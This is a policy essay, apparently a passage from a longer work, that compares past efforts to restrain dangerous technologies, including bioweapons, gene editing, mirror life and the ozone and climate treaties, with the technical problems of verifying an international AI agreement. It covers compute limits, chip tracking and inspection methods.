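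In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The American government suspected a leak but couldn't prove it, and some independent experts found the official story plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Meselson's team visited Sverdlovsk in 1992 and found that most of the victims had been downwind of the plant.

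The programme stayed mostly hidden for 17 years after the Soviet Union signed. If inspectors had had even a 10% chance of finding it each year, it would have had about a one-in-six chance of staying hidden that long. To enforce the ban, other governments would also have needed a response that Soviet leaders feared more than they valued the weapons.

Most members seem to have kept the convention, but most of them had little reason to break it. Biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, and they can infect the side that uses them. The United States gave them up before the convention existed, and it still had nuclear weapons. In 1968 Meselson told the biologist Francis Crick that it would be "lunacy" even to threaten to use a biological weapon, and Crick replied that he was more worried that somebody might come up with a good one.

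I think Crick's point matters more for AI. A promise that nobody can check may hold while the forbidden thing is not very useful, then fail when it becomes useful. Without inspections, even honest members can't prove that they are complying. Some Soviet officials reportedly believed that the Americans had hidden their own programme instead of ending it. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and military secrets without catching cheats.

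### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

*Germline editing* means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations can inherit. It became a practical possibility after 2012, when researchers turned a bacterial defence system called CRISPR into a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. According to *Trust in Science*, the debate over germline editing began in the same way as the earlier one over recombinant DNA, with informal talks among scientists, then a published call for a ban on certain uses, and then a large conference.

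That conference took place in Washington in December 2015, with the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China among its hosts. Its organising committee said it would be irresponsible to use germline editing to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed on the purpose. The committee accepted laboratory research on embryos. It could not punish anyone who ignored its statement.

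In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV normally needs to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but fertility clinics could already keep a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm. The edits also didn't match the natural mutation that protects some people, so nobody knew whether they would work. A third edited child was born the next year.

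Chinese health ministry rules had forbidden this since 2003, but carried no serious penalty. Several American scientists had known about He's plans. Some told him privately that he was wrong, but none made the plans public. The norm was strong enough to make them uncomfortable, but it didn't specify what they should do, and there was no obvious body to report him to.

Soon after the birth became public, He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced similar plans in 2019, but the Russian health ministry called them premature, and no birth is known to have followed.

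The norm's effect is hard to judge. Many laboratories and fertility clinics could have tried what He Jiankui did, yet only three gene-edited children are publicly known. Fear of disgrace probably deterred some people. But the method was also unreliable, many countries already had laws against it, and parents with a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by screening embryos. Commercial interest has since grown. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be safe.

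What one violation costs matters a great deal here. Suppose 1,000 laboratories can do something forbidden, and each has only a 0.1% chance of doing it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Breaking the norm against germline editing exposes a few children to unknown health risks, which is serious for them but doesn't endanger everyone else. A norm that 999 laboratories out of 1,000 obey would therefore be a considerable success for germline editing, but a failure for a technology where a single violation could cause a worldwide catastrophe.

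### Mirror life, before anyone can make it

Many molecules in living things come in one of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. Proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while DNA twists to the right. Chemists can already make some molecules in the opposite form. *Mirror life* would be an organism built entirely from these mirror-image molecules. The first would most likely be a bacterium.

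In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror organisms. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report. Several of the scientists had previously regarded creating such organisms as a long-term goal of their own research.

The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by researchers at the National University of Singapore, outlines the danger. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. Most antibiotics would probably do little to it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might leave it alone. Having fewer usable nutrients might hold it back, but confirming whether it would spread would require making one.

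Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was at least a decade away. A month later, the Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that some researchers therefore considered the alarm premature. These researchers first wanted evidence that mirror life was feasible and that the threat was real.

Waiting for proof is normally reasonable, and it worked well enough with recombinant DNA. But RAND's *Mirror Life*, published in July 2026, argues that watching the technology and managing its harms would fail with mirror life, because the first successful experiment might also make containment impossible. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which lists RAND's main findings, adds that there would be few reliable warning signs. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about superintelligence, though they expect people to keep building towards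 it.

Institutions have responded fairly quickly. More scientists, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Some of the signatories appealed in Think Global Health for this self-restraint to become lasting policy. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board recommended putting international safeguards in place well before mirror life becomes possible. A UNESCO bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium.

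The most concrete step came in July, when the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. A researcher who fails to report forbidden work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The NIH used the same kind of pressure in the 1970s and, as then, stopping privately funded work would require a new law. The policy also mostly permits research done purely on computers, which could become important if Amodei is right that a sufficiently powerful AI model could greatly shorten the time needed to make a mirror bacterium.

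The policy covers much more than mirror life, and biologists have criticised its wording. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules. He thinks the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. Officials had already suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, and these remain on hold. The biologists of 1974 could tell much more easily whether an experiment was on their list.

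The policy may also make cooperation with China harder. RAND wants the United States to work openly with Chinese scientists on a shared assessment of the risk, because secrecy would be impractical and make each side suspect the other. But the new policy bars federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, which Huxiu reports include China. The two governments could still talk, but American agencies couldn't pay for joint experiments in Chinese laboratories.

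Restraint should be easier with mirror bacteria than with AI because they have almost no practical use. RAND still worries about people who reject the warnings, trust their own containment, or think they could use mirror life as a weapon. The steps towards making a mirror bacterium are more tempting. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, and mirror-image drugs can last longer because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down. A mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could produce such drugs cheaply, but it would also bring a mirror cell much closer. Scientists disagree about where to stop. The problem is harder for AI developers because each more capable model is worth a lot of money before anyone knows which one is dangerous.

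Money, secrecy and temptation explain these results better than the legal strength of the agreements does. A voluntary pause held, while a binding treaty failed to stop the largest violation.

| Case | Timing | Number of actors | Ease of detection | Incentive to defect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Soon after the first experiments | Few laboratories, mostly with one funder | Fairly easy in a small field | Low at first, higher once companies competed | The pause held, and the danger proved small |
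| Biological weapons | After several countries had built them | All governments | Very hard | Low for most, high for Soviet leaders | Most members seem to have complied, but the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Germline editing | Three years before the first births | Many laboratories and clinics | Hard before a birth | Fame and perhaps profit | Three known children |
| Mirror life | Probably a decade or more ahead | Few now, probably more later | Few warning signs | Low for the organism, higher for the steps towards it | Nobody has made it yet |

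## Ozone, climate and the measured effect of treaties

The biological cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference mattered most. Two environmental treaties are easier to compare. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gases that warm the climate. For both, governments first agreed on a framework convention without binding limits and negotiated the limits later. Both treaties deal with long-lived gases from many countries, and no country could solve either problem alone. But governments have phased out nearly all the chemicals Montreal originally covered, while the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about 75% between 1990 and 2024.

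### From spray cans to a worldwide ban

Manufacturers began using *chlorofluorocarbons* (CFCs) in refrigerators because the alternatives were poisonous or flammable, and later put them in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Chlorine is not used up in the reaction, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, and scientists had estimated in 1971 that losing 1% of it would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

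*Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), reports that Americans soon cut their purchases of spray cans by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in most spray cans. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, disputed the science, and one of its executives told senators that the theory was "purely speculative". European governments weren't convinced either. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, which made them.

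In 1983 the United States asked other countries to adopt its existing spray-can ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. The Europeans refused. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. This "hole" drew wide public attention and changed the negotiations.

More than 60 countries met in Montreal in September 1987. The Americans had wanted a 95% cut in CFCs and the Europeans a freeze, so they settled on a 50% cut by 1998. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end production and use by 2000. The treaty's members have tightened it repeatedly since, much as Collingridge would have advised.

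Members of the Montreal Protocol also agreed not to trade CFCs with countries that stayed out. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. Sunstein puts the fund's initial size at $400 million. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

### The ozone layer today

According to the last full scientific assessment, in 2022, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization, reports that ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment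 of Ozone Depletion*.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the treaty's success. WMO (2026) reports that the greatest shortfall of ozone in 2025 was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. In 2026 the hole reached 10.5 million square miles, the largest in a decade. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributes this to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes a leading ozone scientist who thinks the hole could have been 1–2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. By that estimate, it was roughly 9–16% smaller than it might have been. The treaty's larger benefit is preventing the damage that growing CFC use would have caused by now.

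Recovery may also take longer than projected in the 2022 assessment. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade. The Montreal Protocol largely exempts those raw materials.

### Kyoto's targets and what happened to them

In Kyoto, rich countries promised to cut their combined emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. Developing countries made no such promise. A few months earlier, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any agreement that exempted them or would seriously harm the American economy. Bill Clinton's government signed the treaty anyway but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The treaty took effect without the United States in 2005.

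Sunstein collected the emissions record up to 2003:

| | Target for 2008–2012, compared with 1990 | Change from 1990 to 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −7% | +13.3% |
| Canada | −6% | +24.2% |
| Japan | −6% | +12.8% |
| European Union | −8% | −1.4% |
| Russia | 0% | −38.5% |
| Ukraine | 0% | −46.2% |

Russia's emissions had already fallen 30% by 1997 because its economy had shrunk. Its target let it return to the 1990 level or sell the unused allowance to countries that exceeded their targets. Most of Germany's reduction also came before it made any commitment, because much of East German industry had closed after reunification.

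Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part in the Kyoto Protocol throughout had complied, although nine needed credits from abroad. As a group they emitted much less than their targets allowed, mostly because the collapse of Eastern European economies had left surplus allowances. Canada had announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, which spared it any consequences for missing its target. Kyoto therefore had a good record of compliance but probably a modest effect on emissions, because countries can easily meet targets that don't require them to change anything.

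### What each treaty was worth to the United States

Sunstein thinks the American government supported the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol mainly because of what it expected each to do for Americans. His Montreal figures come from the EPA and his Kyoto figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The table gives the Montreal figures in billions of 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in billions of 1990 dollars.

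| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with other countries | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| Montreal's cuts, by the US alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto, with other countries | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's cuts, by the US alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

On these figures, a dollar spent on the Montreal Protocol would bring Americans about $170 in benefits, compared with less than four cents for the Kyoto Protocol.

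The United States would gain by cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it had no reason to cheat on the Montreal Protocol. Under the Kyoto Protocol, it would lose even if every other country kept its promises. Neither treaty therefore presented the United States with a prisoner's dilemma.

The United States still needed other countries to cut CFCs, because its own share of the problem was shrinking. The EPA expected the world to lose 50% of its ozone by 2100 without controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% with the treaty. Acting alone was worth the money, but it would hardly have protected the ozone layer in the long run.

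Sunstein presents the numbers as a guide to what officials believed at the time, and he doesn't vouch for them. The estimated costs of Kyoto ranged from $91 billion if countries could trade emission permits worldwide to $852 billion if they couldn't trade at all. The estimated benefits were small partly because Nordhaus and Boyer expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, since it left out the countries where emissions were growing fastest.

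The estimated benefits of the Montreal Protocol depend heavily on how much we value lives saved far in the future. They come largely from preventing most of the five million American skin cancer deaths that the EPA projected by 2165. A benefit of $1,000 in 150 years is worth about $51 today at a discount rate of 2% a year, but less than $3 at 4%. The EPA used a relatively low rate. A lower rate would also have raised the estimated benefits of Kyoto, though probably not enough to close the wide gap between the two treaties.

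Daniel Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities cause climate change and how much more far-reaching the necessary measures are. This is a fair criticism of treating the two treaties as closely comparable. A few dozen companies made CFCs, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels. Orszag and Dinan (2008), of the Congressional Budget Office, agreed that a worldwide system of incentives would make emission cuts cheaper, but thought it much less likely to change which countries benefited from the cuts. A country that expects little damage from warming would still have little reason to pay for them.

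### A treaty that gave countries a reason to join

The economist Scott Barrett had compared the same two treaties in 1999, and Sunstein acknowledges that their conclusions greatly overlap. But Barrett put more weight on enforcement and on *leakage*, which happens when one country's restrictions move the polluting activity to another. He argued that Montreal, unlike Kyoto, changed what countries stood to gain by joining.

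A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose cutting CFCs costs a country 4 and brings it a benefit of only 1, because most of the benefit goes to other countries. The country does better by staying out, whatever the others do. Now suppose members refuse to trade CFCs and related goods with outsiders. If *f* is the share of the world market inside the treaty, staying out costs the country 5*f*, and it will join when

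5f > 4 − 1, which means f > 60%

If a fund pays 1 of the 4, the threshold falls to 40%. Countries want to join only once participation passes the threshold, so none wants to go first. The Montreal Protocol addressed this by not coming into force until at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

A threat to stop trading works only if other countries expect the treaty's members to carry it out. Members of the Montreal Protocol had a selfish reason to do so, since the trade ban kept CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty and undercutting their own. DuPont warned of this danger when it called for broad participation.

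Kyoto had no trade measures. Its members later agreed that a country that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. But the country could refuse to accept a new target, or leave, as Canada did. Trade measures would also have been harder to design than for CFCs. A ban on goods made with CFCs affects refrigerators and some electronics, but nearly every product takes fossil energy to make. Banning goods made with coal, oil or gas would stop most trade, so few governments would believe a threat to do it.

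Sunstein's account fits the United States best, because the country wanted controls before there was a treaty to join. Barrett's account fits the countries that expected to benefit less from protecting the ozone layer. Sunstein notes that many of these countries had little to gain from preventing skin cancer, which mainly threatens people with light skin, and needed payment to take part.

### Did cheap substitutes produce the rules, or rules the substitutes?

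The Montreal Protocol's low cost depended on substitutes for CFCs. People who think technical facts decide such outcomes can point to DuPont, which had once called the ozone theory speculative but in 1986 supported an international freeze on emissions, apparently because it had made good progress with substitutes. CFCs weren't especially profitable, and a worldwide limit would create a market in which American companies had an advantage over foreign ones. Some European officials suspected that the Americans had secretly developed substitutes already. On this reading, governments could agree because chemists' work on substitutes had lowered the cost of a limit.

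The timing of the research, however, suggests that it depended on whether DuPont expected regulation. The company looked for substitutes in the 1970s, when it expected more regulation. It largely stopped around 1981, after Ronald Reagan's election made new rules unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when they looked likely again. DuPont already knew of several promising compounds, but it had little reason to spend money on testing and producing them, because they cost more than CFCs and nobody had to buy them.

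A company in this position will develop a substitute if

q × V > R

where *q* is the probability that governments ban the old product, *V* is the value of the market this would create, and *R* is the cost of research. Suppose the research costs $100 million, and a worldwide ban would create a market worth $800 million. The company should invest if it thinks the chance of a ban is above 12.5%. If only one country might act, and its market is worth $200 million, the chance has to be above 50%. An international agreement can therefore bring a substitute into being before anyone has to obey it.

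DuPont changed its position for the last time after the treaty. Early in March 1988, its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, a panel NASA had set up confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, and within days the company announced that it would stop making them. It had been developing substitutes throughout, so in this case new evidence and public pressure seem to have mattered more than new chemistry.

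Both readings are partly right, but the second explains more of the timing. The substitutes had to be chemically possible, but they would probably have stayed in the laboratory without the prospect of rules. This also weakens Sunstein's comparison a little. He uses the $21 billion cost to explain the American decision, but earlier American decisions had helped to make it that low, and the final cost was lower still. If the cost of safety is AI's counterpart to the price of substitutes, it too may depend on what developers expect governments to require.

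Governments had no comparable substitute for fossil fuels in 1997, when solar power was far too expensive. German subsidies and Chinese factories later helped cut the price of solar panels by around 90% in a decade. Policy therefore also produced a substitute here, but mainly by paying for it, and too late for Kyoto. Clean energy has so far mostly met new demand, so fossil fuel use has kept growing.

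Both treaties have covered *hydrofluorocarbons* (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Their emissions still grew rapidly under Kyoto. In 2016 governments added them to the Montreal Protocol through the Kigali Amendment, which 172 countries had ratified by January 2026. The United States, which never ratified Kyoto, ratified the amendment in 2022 with the votes of more than 20 Republican senators.

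HFCs have the same chemistry and do the same harm under both treaties, so the nature of the problem can't explain why efforts to limit them did better under Montreal. But by 2016 American companies had newer substitutes to sell, and Montreal already had its fund and trade measures. The case shows that countries can agree to limit a greenhouse gas under the right conditions, though it doesn't show which condition was essential.

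### What happens when researchers measure many treaties

Two treaties are a very small sample, as Sunstein warns. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, looked for every quantitative evaluation of a treaty among more than two countries. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, a summary by Steven Hoffman, who led the work. They found 224 evaluations and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones.

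Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Hoffman and colleagues found no measurable overall benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security, and some evaluations found harm. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour. One of the largest benefits in the review was a fall in child labour associated with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

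Hoffman and colleagues also compared four features that negotiators can write into a treaty: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Enforcement includes financial penalties and expulsion from the treaty's institutions. The researchers' published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that they planned this comparison before they saw the data.

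The finding fits the difference between Montreal and Kyoto. It also fits trade treaties, which partly enforce themselves. A country that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs, and its own exporters will complain. Restrictions on CO₂ don't work this way, because a country that responds to another's cheating by polluting more also harms itself and everyone else.

These results are weaker evidence than the title suggests, however. To combine effects on things as different as pollution and torture, the researchers converted each result to a z-statistic:

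z = estimated effect / standard error

The standard error measures the uncertainty of the estimate. If an evaluation finds that a treaty cut pollution by 4%, with a standard error of 2 points, then *z* is 2. With four times as much data, the standard error would fall to about 1 and *z* would rise to 4, although the treaty worked no better. An average of such scores measures how clearly researchers detected effects, and is a much weaker guide to how large those effects were. The average could also be near zero if a few treaties were very successful and many were useless, so the Montreal Protocol could be a great success even if the typical environmental treaty achieves nothing.

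It is also hard to know what would have happened without a treaty. As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the countries most willing to join may be those with the least to change. Others may join because they have a serious problem or want to improve their reputation. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them. Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol and the children's convention, so there are hardly any non-members to compare them with.

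Researchers can instead compare the trend before a treaty with the trend after it, but other things change at the same time. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* points out that governments might have adopted tobacco taxes and smoking bans without the treaty that recommends them, so good evidence that these policies reduce smoking doesn't show that the treaty did.

The order of events also makes a treaty's effect hard to measure. Studies that measured change from the date of signing found larger effects than studies that measured it from ratification, and the date when a treaty came into force seemed to make no difference. Hoffman and colleagues take this as a sign that treaties work more by changing what governments consider normal than through their legal force. But governments may also sign after they have started to change. The United States had banned most CFC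 spray cans nine years before Montreal, and many countries cut their CFC use before the treaty required it.

The same doubt applies to enforcement, because governments accept penalties most easily when they expect to comply anyway. Treaties with penalties may therefore succeed partly because they require what their members already want to do. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties without enforcement, outside trade and finance, are unlikely to be worth the considerable effort. This conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports, and they admit that the evidence needs to improve in quality and breadth. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prescribed no penalties, yet its three original members each stopped the atmospheric tests that the others could detect.

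## Technical facts that make an AI agreement easier or harder

The promises governments are willing to make about AI depend partly on what they can check, as they did with the nuclear test ban of 1963. What they can check depends on facts about chips, algorithms and data centres.

Most proposals focus on computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that are expensive and use a lot of electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. The treaty measures training in *floating-point operations* (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. The coalition would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs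 between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research into better ways of training AI.

These limits are strict. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold for a ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, two of which would ban only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They think their treaty would work technically if governments adopted it now.

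### Few companies make the chips, but millions are already in use

TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could therefore track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production if the tracking failed.

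Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't mean knowing where it is, and the large data centres Epoch AI has located hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred secret sites with 10,000 chips each.

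A rough calculation shows how large a secret site would have to be. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps half of them would be useful in training. A site with *N* chips would then reach MIRI's limit in

10²⁴ / (N × 5 × 10¹⁴) seconds

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | A 10-megawatt load and a large cooling plant |
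| 1,000 | 23 days | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 7.6 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 4 years | Almost nothing |

One program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100 chips if nobody is hiding them. A deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

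A site too small for satellites to recognise could break MIRI's limit within a month. One such run probably wouldn't produce a dangerous system today, since companies have already used a hundred times as much computing power. Because the limit is so low, an agreement could tolerate some undetected cheating, but less as training methods improve.

### The computing power needed for a given result keeps falling

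A study of models from 2012 to 2023 found that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year, the same rate as in the earlier example of a one-year pause. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that two other estimates are close to this, including Amodei's guess of about fourfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

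Some newer estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, also counts improvements in the later stages of training, and estimates 16- to 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about tenfold, with results ranging from twofold to 400-fold, and warns that the method is quite unreliable.

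If a capability takes *C* operations today and the amount needed falls *r*-fold each year, then after *t* years it takes

C / rᵗ

At threefold a year, developers can therefore reach the same capability after two years with a ninth of the computing power, and at tenfold with a hundredth. The last column shows how long it would take before a hypothetical dangerous system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods could be trained under MIRI's limit.

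| Yearly fall | Share needed after two years | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1/4 | 10.0 |
| 3-fold | 1/9 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 1/100 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | 1/3,600 | 1.7 |

Governments could keep lowering the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel do this whenever a new model reaches a given level of performance with less computing power than before. But inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips. To give the same protection after two years, MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall below two at the threefold rate, and to a fraction of one chip at the tenfold rate. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues don't want governments to monitor those.

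This is why MIRI's treaty also restricts research. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also points out that a limit on computing power alone would not stop AI from improving. One discovery can be worth years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven. If research limits slowed the yearly fall in computing power needed from threefold to 1.5-fold, the 6.3 years in the table would become 17.

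Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, according to Scher and colleagues, so inspectors could interview them and governments could protect whistleblowers. But a team could develop a forbidden method on a small secret computer and then use it in a large, approved training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore proposes that inspectors also check approved runs for unfamiliar methods. The research limits are probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because the description of a new method may fit on a few pages.

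A limit on computing power might also slow the search for better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes could account for most of the algorithmic gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more in larger training runs. If so, developers limited to small runs would gain less from such changes. But according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much recent progress may instead come from better training data, which a ban on new algorithms wouldn't prevent.

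### A lead of several months, which a thief could take in hours

An agreement that leaves out a capable developer lasts only until that developer catches up. Finke cites an estimate that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones. Scher and colleagues think that an American pause would gain about six months if China didn't join. An agreement between the two countries might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. Seven months would be enough for the tests in the opening example, but far too short for an alignment problem as hard as the Apollo program.

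Some developers also release *open-weight* models, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that these models were about three months behind the best models on average. An agreement can prevent the next release, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. If one of these models turned out to be dangerous, governments would have to control how people use AI chips as well as how they train new models.

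Finke recommends that members of an agreement give four months' notice before withdrawing, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement bought enough chips to catch up, members could still respond in time to stay ahead.

Theft could end a lead much sooner. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. In 2024, RAND researchers listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and thought that protecting them from the most capable intelligence services would take years of further work.

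Companies can slow the theft of AI models by limiting how much data leaves a research data centre. If the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a 1,000-gigabyte model over the network takes 100 days, which gives guards more time to notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that parties to an agreement might monitor this traffic together. But foreign inspectors could also steal models, so companies and governments will want to limit what they see.

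### What different inspections can detect

Governments could check compliance with an agreement in several ways, none of which is enough alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how ready 20 technical mechanisms are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also covers methods that rely on people, such as interviews and whistleblower programmes. The table combines both papers' findings with those of Koopmanschap and Barten. Its last row is a judgement based on what Baker and colleagues write about staff interviews and whistleblowers.

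| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | New chips that don't reach a registered site | Chips sold before the count began | A registry needs engineering work but no new science |
| Inspecting data centres | Missing or added chips, and tampering with monitors | Secret sites, and what a chip calculated last week | Ready now, but needs many inspectors |
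| Monitoring power | Large secret sites, and perhaps training at known ones | Small sites, and work that looks like something else | Ready for rough checks |
| Checking workloads | False claims about how a developer trained a model | Work on undeclared chips | Mostly needs more research |
| Embedded evaluators | Ignored test results and risky internal use | Whatever staff manage to hide from them | Could start soon |

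Inspectors could also check a registered chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network for these checks would cost less than $1 million over several years. But an owner who wanted to hide an older chip could choose not to install the software the check requires.

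Companies will worry that inspections will expose their trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests inspecting only the largest clusters and opening racks at random to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment. If a company has tampered with 10 racks out of 1,000, inspectors who open 100 have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. If they open 300, the chance is about 97%.

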